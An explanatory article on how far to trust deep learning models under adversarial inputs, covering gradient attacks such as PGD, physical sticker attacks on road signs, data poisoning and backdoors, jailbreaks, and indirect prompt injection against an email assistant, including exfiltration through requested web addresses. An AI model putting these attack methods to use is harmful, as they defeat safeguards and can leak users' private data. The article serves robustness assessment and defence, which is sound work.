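# How far to trust a deep learning model under adversarial inputs, and how to assess it

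## Adversarial inputs and the meaning of trust in a model

An adversarial input is one that someone has chosen to make a machine learning model fail. It may be a photograph with changes too faint to see, an email worded to get past a spam filter, or a message that gets a chatbot to produce what its developer trained it to refuse. The best-studied targets are deep neural networks, programs whose behaviour depends on millions or billions of parameters, which are numbers fitted to examples during training. These networks often do well on data that resemble their training examples, but anyone deciding how far to rely on one has to assess separately how it does on adversarial inputs.

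The weakness is older than deep learning. *Do Gradient-based Explanations Tell Anything About Adversarial Robustness to Android Malware?* (2020) traces its history to 2004, when early work by Dalvi and colleagues, among others, showed that a spammer could easily deceive a linear spam filter with a limited number of well-chosen changes to an email. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues first reported the weakness in deep networks in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013). They made imperceptible changes to a varied set of photographs, and AlexNet, a leading image network of the time, then labelled every altered picture shown in the paper as an ostrich. They called the altered pictures "adversarial examples", which is still the usual name.

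### A classifier, its loss and its gradient

Take a network that sorts small colour photographs into ten classes such as ship, frog and truck, the task set by the standard test collection CIFAR-10. Each photograph has 32 by 32 points with three colour intensities apiece, which makes 3,072 pixel values, and dividing by 255 puts each of them between 0 and 1. Write $x$ for this list of numbers and $\theta$ for the network's parameters. The network computes a score $z_c(x)$ for every class $c$, and its answer is the class with the highest score:

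$$f(x) = \arg\max_c \, z_c(x).$$

Training requires a loss, $L(\theta, x, y)$, which measures how bad an answer is when the correct class is $y$. For classifiers, the usual loss is the cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability the network assigns to the correct class. It is zero when that probability is 1 and grows without limit as the probability approaches 0.

The gradient of the loss with respect to the parameters gives the rate at which the loss would rise if each parameter increased slightly. Training consists of many small steps in the opposite direction. The same computation also yields the gradient with respect to the input, written $\nabla_x L$, which contains 3,072 numbers, one for each pixel value. An attacker who has the parameters can use this gradient to change the image in a direction that increases the loss, while leaving the parameters unchanged.

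### What counts as an adversarial input

An altered picture exposes an error only if the right answer has stayed the same. Repainting a frog until it is a truck, and getting the answer "truck", is no failure. So the definition needs a limit on the attacker. That limit is the perturbation set $S(x)$, all the altered versions of $x$ that the attacker may submit. For images, researchers usually draw it with a norm, a single number for the size of a change:

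$$S(x) = \{\, x' \in [0,1]^d : \|x' - x\|_p \le \varepsilon \,\}.$$

Here $d$ is the number of pixel values and $\varepsilon$ is the attacker's budget. An adversarial input is any $x'$ in $S(x)$ for which $f(x') \ne y$. In a targeted attack, the attacker wants one particular wrong answer, so the condition becomes $f(x') = y_{\text{target}}$.

Most studies measure the change to an image with one of two norms. The largest-change norm, $\|\delta\|_\infty = \max_i |\delta_i|$, is the largest change to any pixel value, so an attacker with budget $\varepsilon$ may change every value by up to $\varepsilon$ at once. The Euclidean norm, $\|\delta\|_2 = \sqrt{\sum_i \delta_i^2}$, is the ordinary distance between the original and altered images, so its budget limits the combined size of the changes. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020), a public ranking of attack-resistant image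 classifiers, set the CIFAR-10 budgets at 8/255 for the largest change and 0.5 for Euclidean distance. The first budget allows every value to change by up to eight of the 256 brightness levels, while the second allows a single value to change by half its range, or all 3,072 values by a little over two levels each.

The field chose these budgets by convention, because a change of that size should not alter the true class. Croce and colleagues call resistance to small norm-bounded changes necessary but not sufficient. A picture rotated by a few degrees looks the same to a person but may lie far outside the allowed set. Definitions also differ slightly. *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* (Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues, 2026) requires the network's answer to change, $f(x') \ne f(x)$, whereas the ranking requires it to be wrong. The two conditions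 differ only for pictures that the network misclassifies before they are altered.

### How small changes add up

*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) uses a linear model to explain why a change of eight brightness levels can matter. The model's score is a weighted sum $w^\top x$ of the pixel values, so a change $\delta$ moves the score by $w^\top \delta$. Under the largest-change norm, the attacker raises the score most by changing every value by the full $\varepsilon$ in the direction of its weight's sign, $\delta = \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(w)$. Every term of $w^\top \delta$ is then positive, so with $n$ pixel values and weights of average absolute value $m$, the score rises by $\varepsilon m n$.

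For a small photograph with 3,072 values and a model whose weights are all of size 0.01, changing one value by 8/255 shifts the score by 0.01 × 8/255, or about 0.0003, which is negligible. Changing every value by that amount can shift the score by 3,072 times as much, about 0.96. If the margin between two classes is 0.5, that is enough for an attacker to change the decision.

If the same changes have random signs instead, most of them cancel, and the score typically moves by $\varepsilon m \sqrt{n}$, about 0.017. The aligned change moves it $\sqrt{3072}$ times as far, a factor of roughly 55, though both pictures differ from the original by exactly the same amount at every value. Repeated random draws would not help, because the chance that a draw achieves even half the aligned movement is below $e^{-n/8} = e^{-384}$, or less than one in $10^{166}$, by a standard bound on such sums (Hoeffding's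 inequality). An attacker who knows the weights finds the full movement without any search. Under the Euclidean budget of 0.5, the largest achievable movement is smaller, about 0.28, but the arithmetic has the same form.

Goodfellow and colleagues tested aligned pixel changes on logistic regression, a linear model, which distinguished handwritten 3s from 7s with an error rate of 1.6%. With changes of 0.25 per pixel, the error rate was 99%. Changes of that size are nominally large, but digit images are nearly pure black and white, and people read the altered ones without difficulty. Deep networks share this weakness even though they are not linear, and researchers still disagree about why.

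### Projected gradient descent

For a deep network there is no single weight vector to align with, but the gradient $\nabla_x L$ plays its part near any given picture. Goodfellow and colleagues simply took one step of full size along its signs, $x + \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y))$, and called this the fast gradient sign method. One step is crude, because the slopes change along the way. The standard search takes many small steps and recomputes the gradient after each. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made it the reference method for deep networks under the name projected gradient descent:

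$$x^{(t+1)} = \Pi_{S(x)}\!\left( x^{(t)} + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^{(t)}, y)\big) \right).$$

Projected gradient descent starts at a random point of the perturbation set and computes the gradient of the loss there. It moves every pixel value by a small step $\alpha$ in whichever direction raises the loss, then applies the projection $\Pi$, which returns the picture to the nearest point of $S(x)$. For the largest-change norm, this means clipping any value that is more than $\varepsilon$ from the original or outside the range from 0 to 1. The method repeats the update and projection, and if the model's answer is still correct at the end, it starts again from another random point. It is called descent because raising the loss is equivalent to lowering its negative. Against their CIFAR-10 network, with a budget of eight brightness levels, Mądry and colleagues used between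 seven and twenty steps of two levels each. The method is still in regular use, and Stevinson and colleagues ran it with fifty steps and five restarts.

Such a local search might miss the worst picture in the set. Mądry and colleagues started the search from 100,000 random points around each of several test images and found that the final losses were close together, with no outliers. They conjectured that no other method relying on gradients alone would do much better, but granted that isolated, worse points might exist that gradient methods would not find. A successful search therefore shows that the model can be fooled near that test image, while a failed one leaves the question open.

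An early case shows how a failed search for adversarial inputs can make a model look more robust than it is. *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (Biggio, Corona and colleagues, 2017; first presented in 2013) had already attacked classifiers by gradient steps with a projection, and *Towards Adversarial Malware Detection* (2018) traces the later image attacks on deep networks to the same formulation. The main target of the 2013 attack was software that detects malicious PDF files by counting keywords. An attacker can add keywords freely but cannot easily delete them without breaking the file, so the perturbation set contained only files with up to a given number of additions. Five to ten additions were almost always enough to evade a linear detector. Small neural networks looked much more robust at first, but their score was almost flat far from the decision boundary, so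 the search stopped for lack of a gradient to follow. Biggio and colleagues then added a term that drew the file towards typical harmless ones, and evasion rose sharply.

### Attacks on inputs and attacks on training data

These attacks all target a trained model. Others occur during training, and an assessor has to look for them in different places. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the US National Institute of Standards and Technology's taxonomy, classifies attacks partly by the stage at which they occur.

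Attacks on inputs include altered images and two attacks on language models. In a jailbreak, the user writes a message that gets the model to do what its developer trained it to refuse. In a prompt injection, the user may be innocent, and the hostile instructions are in material the model reads on the user's behalf, such as a web page or an incoming email. Vassilev and colleagues call these direct prompting attacks and indirect prompt injection. Text has no obvious counterpart to a limit of eight brightness levels on changes to an image. A jailbreaker can type anything that fits in the message box, so the perturbation set is hard to write down. But with both images and text, the attacker has a goal, a range of permitted inputs, and some way of telling which inputs come closer to achieving the goal.

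Poisoning is the corruption of training data. It may aim to make the model worse in general or to make it wrong on chosen cases. Poisoning can also plant a backdoor, a hidden trigger such as a small mark that makes the finished model give the attacker's answer whenever it appears in a picture. A backdoor attack involves both training data and inputs, since the attacker must first plant the trigger and later use it. Backdoors are hard to detect by testing a model from outside, because a backdoored model can behave well on every input that lacks the trigger, and a tester who does not know the trigger has no particular reason to try it.

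### What average accuracy leaves out

The usual test of a classifier reports its clean accuracy, the share of unaltered test inputs that it gets right. Robust accuracy is the share that it gets right whatever the attacker does within the perturbation set:

$$\text{clean} = \Pr\big[f(x) = y\big], \qquad \text{robust} = \Pr\big[f(x') = y \ \text{ for all } x' \in S(x)\big].$$

Standard accuracy is an average over pictures as they happen to come, while robust accuracy is an average over the worst version of each picture. Errors too rare to affect standard accuracy can still greatly reduce robust accuracy. Suppose that one in a million pictures near the typical photograph produces a wrong answer. A test on 10,000 random pictures would turn up 0.01 such errors on average, so it would almost certainly find none. An attacker needs only one and can use the model's gradient to find it. Biggio and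 colleagues object that ordinary testing assumes future inputs will come from the same source as the test set, an assumption that fails when an attacker changes the source.

Mądry and colleagues trained a digit classifier to 99.2% accuracy, which fell to 6.4% under the one-step attack. Random noise does much less damage than changes chosen to cause errors. In tests by Szegedy and colleagues, random noise with a typical size of 0.1 per pixel caused no errors in two digit networks, while chosen changes averaging about 0.06 reduced the same networks to 0% accuracy on the same images. Even when noise made the digits hardly readable, a classifier was right on 51% of them. Networks can also be highly confident when they are wrong. One of the networks that Goodfellow and colleagues attacked got 89.4% of the altered digits wrong, with an average confidence of 97.6%.

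Clean accuracy is not enough to rank two models by their performance under attack. In the listings of Croce and colleagues, a network with ordinary training has 94.78% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 but 0.0% robust accuracy at the 8/255 budget. The most robust model for that budget in *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) has 75.28% robust accuracy, although its clean accuracy is about a point lower, at 93.6%. Both robust figures are upper bounds, since they count only the failures that a particular set of attacks found.

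### Accuracy, reliability, robustness and trust

The ordinary network in that ranking has a third score, 73.46%, on pictures with common corruptions, which are artificial versions of the blur, noise and bad weather that spoil photographs by accident. The same parameters therefore score 94.78%, 73.46% and 0.0% on tests that measure different things. Accuracy is how often the model is right on data like its test set. Reliability is whether it keeps working under the disturbances that occur in ordinary use. Robustness, in the sense that matters under attack, is whether it stays right when someone deliberately chooses the disturbance.

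In *Towards a holistic approach for AI trustworthiness assessment*, Mattioli, Sohier and colleagues (2023) distinguish trustworthiness, a property of the system that is estimated from evidence, from trust, which also includes the subjective opinion of whoever relies on the system. People can trust a system far more or far less than it deserves. They add that trustworthiness cannot strictly be measured, because measurement compares a physical property with a reference quantity of the same kind, and trustworthiness has no standard unit. Assessors can instead rate its attributes on scales, and which attributes matter depends on the application.

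*A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (Huang, Kroening and colleagues, 2018) borrows a stricter standard from the car and aircraft industries, under which a user can trust a system if an authority has certified it before deployment and someone can explain its behaviour afterwards. Its requirements for certification include robustness to small input changes. This standard suits a model under attack less well than a component whose working conditions an authority can fix in advance, because the attacker partly controls those conditions. A pass with no further detail also doesn't show which attacker the examiners considered.

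A more useful notion is the degree of trust, which is how much reliance on a model the evidence justifies for a stated use and a stated attacker. The ordinary CIFAR-10 network, with its three scores, shows why both have to be stated. Someone who uses it to sort a private photo collection has no attacker and loses little by a mistake, so the first two scores are the relevant ones, and they justify a good deal of reliance. If an online marketplace uses the same network to block pictures of forbidden goods, the sellers of those goods control every pixel they upload. If they also have the network's parameters, they can run projected gradient descent, and the evidence justifies almost no reliance on the network as the only barrier.

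Croce and colleagues point out that norm-bounded attacks can be realistic where people submit images as digital files, but that attacks in the physical world differ considerably and usually take much more work. The 0.0% is therefore not enough to judge whether the network can be trusted with images from a camera in a locked factory hall. The degree of trust can also change while the model stays the same. Suppose the marketplace had tested its filter only against sellers who see nothing but "accepted" or "rejected". If someone then publishes the filter's parameters, those tests no longer represent the sellers it faces, because sellers can now use the parameters to plan their attacks.

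## Stating what the model is trusted to withstand

If the marketplace had written down that its tests covered only sellers who see "accepted" or "rejected", anyone could have noticed that publishing the parameters made those tests obsolete. Such a statement is called a threat model, and it sets out what attackers want, what they know, what they may change and what resources they have. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) points out that without a threat model, a claim of robustness is often either impossible to refute or trivially false. For example, "the filter is robust" is trivially false if the attacker may overwrite the network's parameters, and impossible to refute if the filter's maker can dismiss every successful attack as unrealistic.

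A threat model also limits which attacks a tester can use to refute a claim. If a developer claims resistance to changes of Euclidean length up to 1.5, a tester who succeeds with some other kind of change has learned something useful about the model but has not refuted the claim.

### Goal, access and permitted changes

Vassilev and colleagues sort attackers' goals into four groups: stopping other people from using the system (availability), making it produce outputs that suit the attacker (integrity), extracting private information (privacy) and, for generative models, getting around the owner's restrictions on outputs (misuse). Their taxonomy also gives each attack a code, such as NISTAML.022 for evading a classifier and NISTAML.015 for indirect prompt injection. The codes help two parties confirm they mean the same attack, but they don't always identify the attacker's goal. Indirect prompt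 injection appears under availability, integrity and privacy, because a hostile email could make an assistant stall, summarise falsely or forward private mail.

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) uses three levels of attacker access. A white-box attacker has the model's parameters and can compute gradients. A black-box attacker can only submit inputs and see either the scores of all possible answers or just the final output. An attacker who sees scores can estimate the gradient from how they change when the input is changed slightly. One who sees only the final output can still search along the boundary where the answer changes. Recent black-box methods typically need fewer than 1,000 queries, according to Vassilev and colleagues, but *Do Not Overestimate Black-Box Attacks* reports that such attacks do worse against commercial cloud services than published success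 rates of over 95% suggest. A model that withstands white-box attackers also withstands black-box attackers, but the reverse does not hold.

The third choice is the perturbation set. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) distinguishes five cases, from the most to the least restricted attacker.

| Case | What the attacker may submit | Example |
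|---|---|---|
| Indistinguishable change | A given input, altered so that nobody can notice | None that Gilmer and colleagues found compelling |
| Content-preserving change | A given input, altered in any way that keeps its content | A pirated boxing match, cropped to get past a copyright filter |
| Non-suspicious input | Anything that seems genuine to a person | A disguise that gets past both a face scanner and a guard |
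| Content-constrained input | Anything that carries the attacker's payload | Spam, or malware that still runs |
| Unconstrained input | Anything at all | Whatever a thief holds up to a stolen phone's face lock |

Norm budgets such as 8/255 come closest to the first case. In the last three, the attacker has no original to stay close to. A spammer, for example, can compose an image from scratch.

### Attempts, computing and what counts as failure

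Tests on a copy of the model and attempts on the live system need separate limits. An attacker with a copy can test inputs indefinitely, but a social media site might ban a user at the first forbidden upload, as Gilmer and colleagues note. A limit of one live attempt is then reasonable, provided the site enforces the ban and a banned user cannot open another account.

Nasr and colleagues set no artificial limit on the attacker's computing power, because they want to know whether a defence works at all. They think a defence that falls to a cluster of graphics processors running for 24 hours has nothing like the security of a cipher, which would take more computation to break than anyone has. In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2023) start from economics. They argue that any attack succeeds given enough resources, so a defence still has value if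 it only makes attacks more expensive or stops only poorly informed attackers. These positions are compatible if a claim about what a defence withstands states the attacker's budget. A query count alone is a poor measure of that budget, because attackers also spend working time. In a 2021 contest to get phishing pages past a detector, the winning team used 320 queries and the third-placed team used 608, but the third-placed team submitted first and the winners last.

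The definition of failure is easy to overlook. For a malware detector, the only error that matters may be classifying a malicious file as harmless. For a camera in a moving car, someone has to decide how many misread frames count as missing a sign.

### Why the attacker knows the defence

The cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs argued in 1883 that a cipher should remain secure even if the enemy knows how it works, as long as the key stays secret. Carlini and colleagues apply this principle to machine learning. The defender has to commit to a design first, and an attacker may then have months to study it, so a test against someone unaware of the defence is a bare minimum. The same holds for black-box claims, which assume that the attacker lacks the model's parameters but still knows what kind of defence is in place.

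The defender may keep a secret if it is easy to replace after a leak and nobody can extract it by querying the system. Random numbers drawn afresh for each input meet both conditions. A fixed random vector added to every output fails the second, because an attacker can recover it by subtracting the expected output from the observed one.

A network's parameters are hard to keep secret, and replacing them means training again. Vassilev and colleagues describe an attack that recovered part of the parameters of commercial language models through specially crafted queries. Copying a whole network exactly is much harder, so a developer can sometimes defend a black-box claim, but should have to argue for it.

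### Do real attackers behave like this?

Much research on adversarial inputs assumes an attacker who computes gradients and makes tiny changes. Gilmer and colleagues looked for a real product whose attackers would need to work this way and found none. A motorist avoiding traffic cameras would do better to spray the number plate than to design a subtle pattern for it. Malware authors rewrite their programs freely.

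Gilmer and colleagues also showed that a small-norm result may cover little. They attacked the digit network that Mądry and colleagues had trained to resist small changes, which was still unbroken within its perturbation budget. They left each digit alone but altered the background as much as they liked, and this reduced the network's robust accuracy to 0%. In a second attack, they drew random lines across the image without knowledge of the model and needed a median of six queries to find an error.

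Another objection is that an attacker can submit unaltered pictures until the model gets one wrong. Many defences against small changes make this easier because they lower clean accuracy. Goodfellow, one of the co-authors, disagreed with this part of the argument. In his view, security depends on whether errors are easy to find, repeatable and shared between models, and the total volume of errors is a poor guide to this. The one-step gradient attack, for example, reaches a vanishingly small part of the space of images but finds errors there very reliably.

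Apruzzese and colleagues looked for gradient attacks in a public database of AI incidents and found no evidence of any. They then examined webpages that had left a security company's phishing detector uncertain. According to Vassilev and colleagues, the evasive pages used simple tricks such as cropping, masking and blurring images. Fraud against face recognition looks similar. In the second half of 2020, the identity service ID.me found more than 80,000 attempts to fool its checks, using methods that included masks, deepfakes and other people's pictures. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) argues that gradient attacks are also unrealistic against software that detects network intrusions, because outsiders have neither the gradients nor a way to query the system.

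This is good evidence about which attacks to expect first, but weaker evidence that gradient attacks don't happen. A successful evasion may never reach an incident database, and Apruzzese and colleagues answer their own question with "We cannot prove it (yet)". An attacker can also find the same inputs without gradients. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) describes an attacker who tries random neighbouring files and keeps the best. Gradients mainly make this search faster, for testers as well as attackers.

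Carlini and colleagues concede that small-norm attacks match real threats poorly, but defend them as a minimum test because a model that fails against small changes will almost certainly fail in more realistic settings. The argument is certain to hold if the real attacker has the same access and can make all of the small changes, $S_{\text{small}}(x) \subseteq S_{\text{real}}(x)$, since every failure in the first set is then a failure in the second. A seller who uploads image files can make all of these changes, but someone putting stickers on a road sign may not be able to.

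### Stickers on road signs

Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, attacked a real stop sign with black and white stickers meant to pass for graffiti. A physical attacker cannot alter the background, a camera may not register very faint changes, and the picture varies with distance, angle and light. So they searched for one change $\delta$ that works across many photographs $x_i$ of the sign:

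$$\min_\delta \; \lambda \|M\delta\|_p + \mathrm{NPS} + \mathbb{E}_{x_i}\, L\big(\theta,\, x_i + T_i(M\delta),\, y_{\text{target}}\big).$$

The mask $M$ confines the change to chosen patches of the sign, and $T_i$ shifts and rotates the patches to match each photograph. The first term keeps the change small, the second penalises colours that a printer cannot reproduce, and the third is the average loss for the answer the attacker wants. The classifier gave the attacker's chosen speed limit as its answer in 100% of the laboratory images and 84.8% of the video frames from a moving car.

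The attackers had full access to a classifier they had built themselves, and it only had to name a sign already cropped out of the scene. *Adversarial camera stickers* (2019) reports that other researchers soon showed the same attack failing against detectors, which must also find the sign. *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) reports printed signs that consistently fooled one commercial system in real driving.

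*Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2024) reports the broadest test on real cars. The team designed stickers using public sign-recognition models and tried them on four popular car models, in 30 combinations of car, sign, attack method and public model. The stickers never worked in 28 combinations. In the other two, both involving the same car model, they hid a stop sign on all three runs. The overall success rate was 6.67%. The attacks' inventors had reported an average of 51.6% for transfer between research models.

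One reason may be that three of the four cars remember a sign, once detected, until they have passed it. To hide a sign from these cars, the stickers have to work at every moment of the approach, whereas a fake sign has to be detected only once. If the stickers work at each of ten moments with probability 0.9, independently, they hide the sign with probability $0.9^{10}$, or about 35%. Memory cannot be the whole explanation, though, because the one car without it resisted every attack, and the car that the stickers fooled had it.

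Gilmer and colleagues objected to the sticker scenario because anyone who wants cars to miss a stop sign can put a bag over it or knock it down. Their argument is sound as far as the car's design goes, since the car has to cope with missing signs anyway. But stickers still matter, because an attack that passers-by overlook can stay in place longer. Stickers may also take little skill to design. *Adversarial Universal Stickers* (2025) reports that one plain black or white sticker, at the same position on different signs, could make a research classifier misread them, although the tests used Street View images rather than physical signs.

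Here the critics are right that laboratory success rates are little guide to cars in general, but the average would do little to reassure the owners of one particular model. The small-norm minimum helps less in this case than its defenders suggest. Stickers change a few pixels by a lot, so they fall outside a budget of eight brightness levels, which instead allows faint changes across the whole picture that no sticker can produce. Failing the small-norm test is a warning about a sign classifier, but passing it is almost no evidence that the classifier can withstand stickers.

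A test with stickers also has to match the claim. In *Distilling Vision-Language Models for Robust Traffic Sign Perception in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), two printed bars covered about 19% of a real speed-limit sign. Networks with the proposed defence read it correctly in 12 of 16 cases, compared with 6 of 16 for ordinary networks. But the researchers designed the bars against other models and took every photograph from less than five metres away. The result does not yet show how well the defended networks withstand an attacker who has access to them, or whether they can read the altered sign from the much greater distance at which a car must start braking.

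### Two claims that a test can refute

The following claim for a road-sign classifier fills in every choice. Its numbers are illustrative.

> The attacker wants the classifier to miss a stop sign. They have its parameters, know its defences, and may use 1,000 hours of graphics-processor time and test attacks on their own copy without limit. They may try up to ten designs of printed stickers per sign, each covering up to 20% of the sign's face, and may change nothing else in the scene. Nine in ten people who see the altered sign for one second must still call it a stop sign. For each design, a car approaches three times in daylight at up to 50 km/h. The attack succeeds if, on at least two approaches, the classifier has not labelled the sign "stop" in five consecutive frames by the time the car is 30 metres away. No attack succeeds on any sign that the classifier recognises by this measure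 when the sign has no stickers.

One sign is enough to refute this claim. That is not true of the claim "the classifier withstands physical tampering". If a tester puts a bag over the sign, the maker can reply that a bag is not tampering in the intended sense. If stickers cause errors in half the frames, the maker can point to the other half. If better stickers cause errors in every frame, the maker can object that no vandal has the model's parameters. Each reply is reasonable on its own, but together they leave no result that could count against the claim.

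The second claim is for an assistant that reads an employee's email, browses the web and sends messages.

> The attacker is an outsider who wants the assistant to send any part of the employee's mailbox to an address or website the employee has not approved. They know the model, the developer's instructions and the defences, but do not have the model's parameters or the employee's password. They may rehearse 10,000 times on their own account, seeing only final outputs, and use 1,000 hours of GPU time. They may then send the employee ten emails with any content, visible or hidden. The employee asks only for routine work, such as a summary of the day's mail. An attack succeeds if the network log shows mailbox content going to an unapproved destination, even if the assistant also does the work correctly. No attack within these limits succeeds.

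The mention of websites matters because Vassilev and colleagues describe injections that make a model leak data by requesting a web address that contains the data. Under the vague version, "the assistant is protected against prompt injection", the maker could dismiss such a leak by saying that no email was sent. The maker could also dismiss an attack that worked only after 400 rehearsals by saying that nobody would be so persistent.

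The precise claim is also narrow. An assistant would pass the test even if it told the employee that a fraudulent invoice was genuine, as long as it leaked nothing. A company that pays invoices based on the assistant's summaries therefore needs a second claim, in which the attacker's goal is to make the assistant present a fraudulent invoice as genuine.

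## What different attacks have in common and what follows for defence

The email assistant needed a second claim because a test for leaked mail is no evidence about fraudulent invoices. But different attacks do share some properties, so an assessor doesn't have to start from scratch for each one. Small effects add up, a single change can work on many inputs, an attack built on one model often works on another, and models rely on patterns that predict well but are easy to disturb. A defender can use these properties to learn which safeguards are likely to fail together. It is much less clear that a defence against one attack will stop another, and for image classifiers most of the evidence is discouraging.

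### Many small effects, and one change for many inputs

In the linear model discussed earlier, no single pixel was responsible for the changed decision, so the defender has no particular pixel to protect, and a check for individual suspicious values will miss the attack. Ignoring half of the pixels would not help either. It would halve the largest change the attacker can make to the model's score, but the margin between the classes is a sum over the same pixels and would typically shrink by about half too. A defence has to reduce the ratio of the largest possible change in the score, $\varepsilon \sum_i |w_i|$, to the margin.

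The best change in that model depends only on the weights, so an attacker can compute it once and add it to any picture, apart from pixels that are already fully black or white. Researchers call such a change a universal perturbation. Universal perturbations also exist for deep networks, but they are harder to find because the gradient differs from one picture to the next. In *Understanding Adversarial Transfer*, Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) trained ten image networks that differed only in their random seed, then searched for one pattern that would push 20 pictures of the same class into another chosen class. The pattern worked about as well, or slightly less well, on networks not used in the search. However, the researchers set the limit on the largest change at 0.25 or more, well above the usual 8/255 (about 0.03).

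The same team looked for universal text attacks on vision-language models, which take both images and text. They used 25 requests and two models at a time to search for a string of characters that would turn harmful requests into jailbreaks. On 14 other models, the success rate of a single string ranged from 0% to 100%.

Universal changes weaken any defence that limits attempts, such as banning users after one forbidden upload. An attacker who has perfected a universal change on a copy of the model may need only one attempt, and can share the change with hundreds of other account holders. Because the same change is reused, a defender who knows the pattern can easily find it in later uploads. However, blocking that pattern does not fix the model's weakness, and the attacker can search for another change.

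### Features that predict well but break easily

Suppose a fine texture were on average two brightness levels lighter in photographs of dogs than in photographs of cats. A classifier would gain accuracy by using this difference, and an attacker allowed to change each pixel by up to eight levels could reverse it. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argue in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that real image collections contain many such patterns and that networks depend on them.

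They define a feature as any function $f$ from inputs to numbers, scaled to have mean zero and variance one. With two classes labelled $y = +1$ and $y = -1$, a feature is useful if it correlates with the label, and robustly useful if some of that correlation survives the attacker's worst change:

$$\mathbb{E}[\,y f(x)\,] \ge \rho > 0, \qquad \mathbb{E}\Big[\min_{\delta} \, y f(x+\delta)\Big] \ge \gamma > 0.$$

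A fragile, or "non-robust", feature helps a network predict the correct label, but an adversary can make it misleading with a small change to the input. Ordinary training rewards only predictive usefulness, so it does not favour an ear over a faint texture that predicts equally well.

In one experiment, researchers trained a network on pictures with wrong labels. They took a picture of, say, a dog, altered it slightly until an ordinary network classified it as a cat, and labelled it "cat". To a person, the resulting training set looked mislabelled throughout. Yet a new network trained on it did well on unaltered test pictures with correct labels. The faint changes must therefore have contained patterns that also go with cats in ordinary photographs, because the new network could not have learned anything useful from meaningless quirks of the first.

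In a companion experiment, Ilyas and colleagues rebuilt each training picture to keep mainly the features used by an attack-resistant network. A new network trained in the ordinary way on these pictures had substantial accuracy under attack. If this is right, a defender cannot fix the weakness like a software bug, because resisting attack means giving up signals that help on ordinary inputs, and a new network trained on the original data will tend to learn them again.

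In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) object that these patterns are useful only in a narrow sense. They trained networks on pictures containing only robust or only fragile features, using ordinary labelled training and three methods that learn without labels. With labelled training on Tiny ImageNet, a collection of small photographs in 200 classes, fragile features gave 64.5% of the accuracy that natural pictures gave. With contrastive learning, which trains a network to match two altered copies of the same picture, they gave only 7.4%. Robust features gave 88.0% with labelled training and 77.5% with contrastive learning. Li and colleagues therefore see fragile features as shortcuts tied to one way of training.

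This narrows the theory, but the danger remains because an attacker only needs the deployed classifier to use the shortcut. Li and colleagues found that adversarial inputs hardly transfer between networks trained by different methods, so a backup network trained in a different way should be a more independent check than another ordinary classifier. They also found that training on the supposedly robust pictures gave only limited robustness against stronger attacks, which weakens the evidence from the companion experiment. Ilyas and colleagues allow for other causes, and mention adversarial inputs that another researcher built without using fragile features.

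### Superposition

A different explanation concerns how the network represents concepts. Each layer turns its input into a list of numbers, and researchers often treat a learned concept, such as fur or wheels, as a direction in the space of such lists. A space with $m$ dimensions has room for only $m$ directions at right angles to one another, but networks can store more features than that by using directions that overlap a little, which is called superposition. Stevinson and colleagues point out that ResNet-18, a standard image network, picks one of 1,000 classes from a layer with 512 dimensions.

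If feature $i$ is present with strength $a_i$ and has direction $v_i$ of length one, the layer holds $h = \sum_i a_i v_i$. Reading off feature $j$ gives

$$v_j^\top h = a_j + \sum_{i \ne j} a_i\, v_j^\top v_i.$$

The sum on the right is interference from the other features. On ordinary inputs, few features are active at once, so the sum stays small, and the network can learn to ignore small readings. An attacker can activate many features slightly, in a combination that ordinary data never contain, and choose the signs so that the interference adds up.

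To find the best combination, take a linear network with $h = Vx$ and class scores $z_c = w_c^\top h$, where the columns of $V$ are the directions $v_i$. A change $\delta$ to the input moves the gap between the attacker's class $k$ and the correct class $j$ by $(w_k - w_j)^\top V\delta$. For a fixed Euclidean length, this is largest when $\delta$ points the same way as the vector it is multiplied by:

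$$\delta \propto V^\top (w_k - w_j).$$

The attacker should therefore change each input feature in proportion to how much its direction overlaps with $w_k - w_j$, even if the feature is unrelated to either class. The input $x$ does not appear in the formula, so in a linear network the best change is again universal.

A small example shows the effect. A network receives the evidence for each of three classes and should output the class with the most, but its layer has only two dimensions. The layer stores the three features along $v_1 = (1, 0)$, $v_2 = (0, 1)$ and $v_3 = (1, -1)/\sqrt{2}$, and each class score is the dot product of the layer's state $h$ with that class's direction. For the input $(0.4, 0.6, 0)$, $h = (0.4, 0.6)$ and the scores are 0.4, 0.6 and −0.14, so the network correctly outputs class 2.

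An attacker who wants class 1 computes each feature direction's overlap with $v_1 - v_2$. The overlaps are 1, −1 and $\sqrt{2}$, so the third feature has the largest. With a budget of 0.11, the attacker changes the input to $(0.455, 0.545, 0.078)$. Class 2 still has the most evidence, but the layer now holds $h = (0.51, 0.49)$ and the network answers class 1. If the layer had three dimensions and the feature directions were at right angles, each score would equal the evidence for its class and the answer would have stayed correct.

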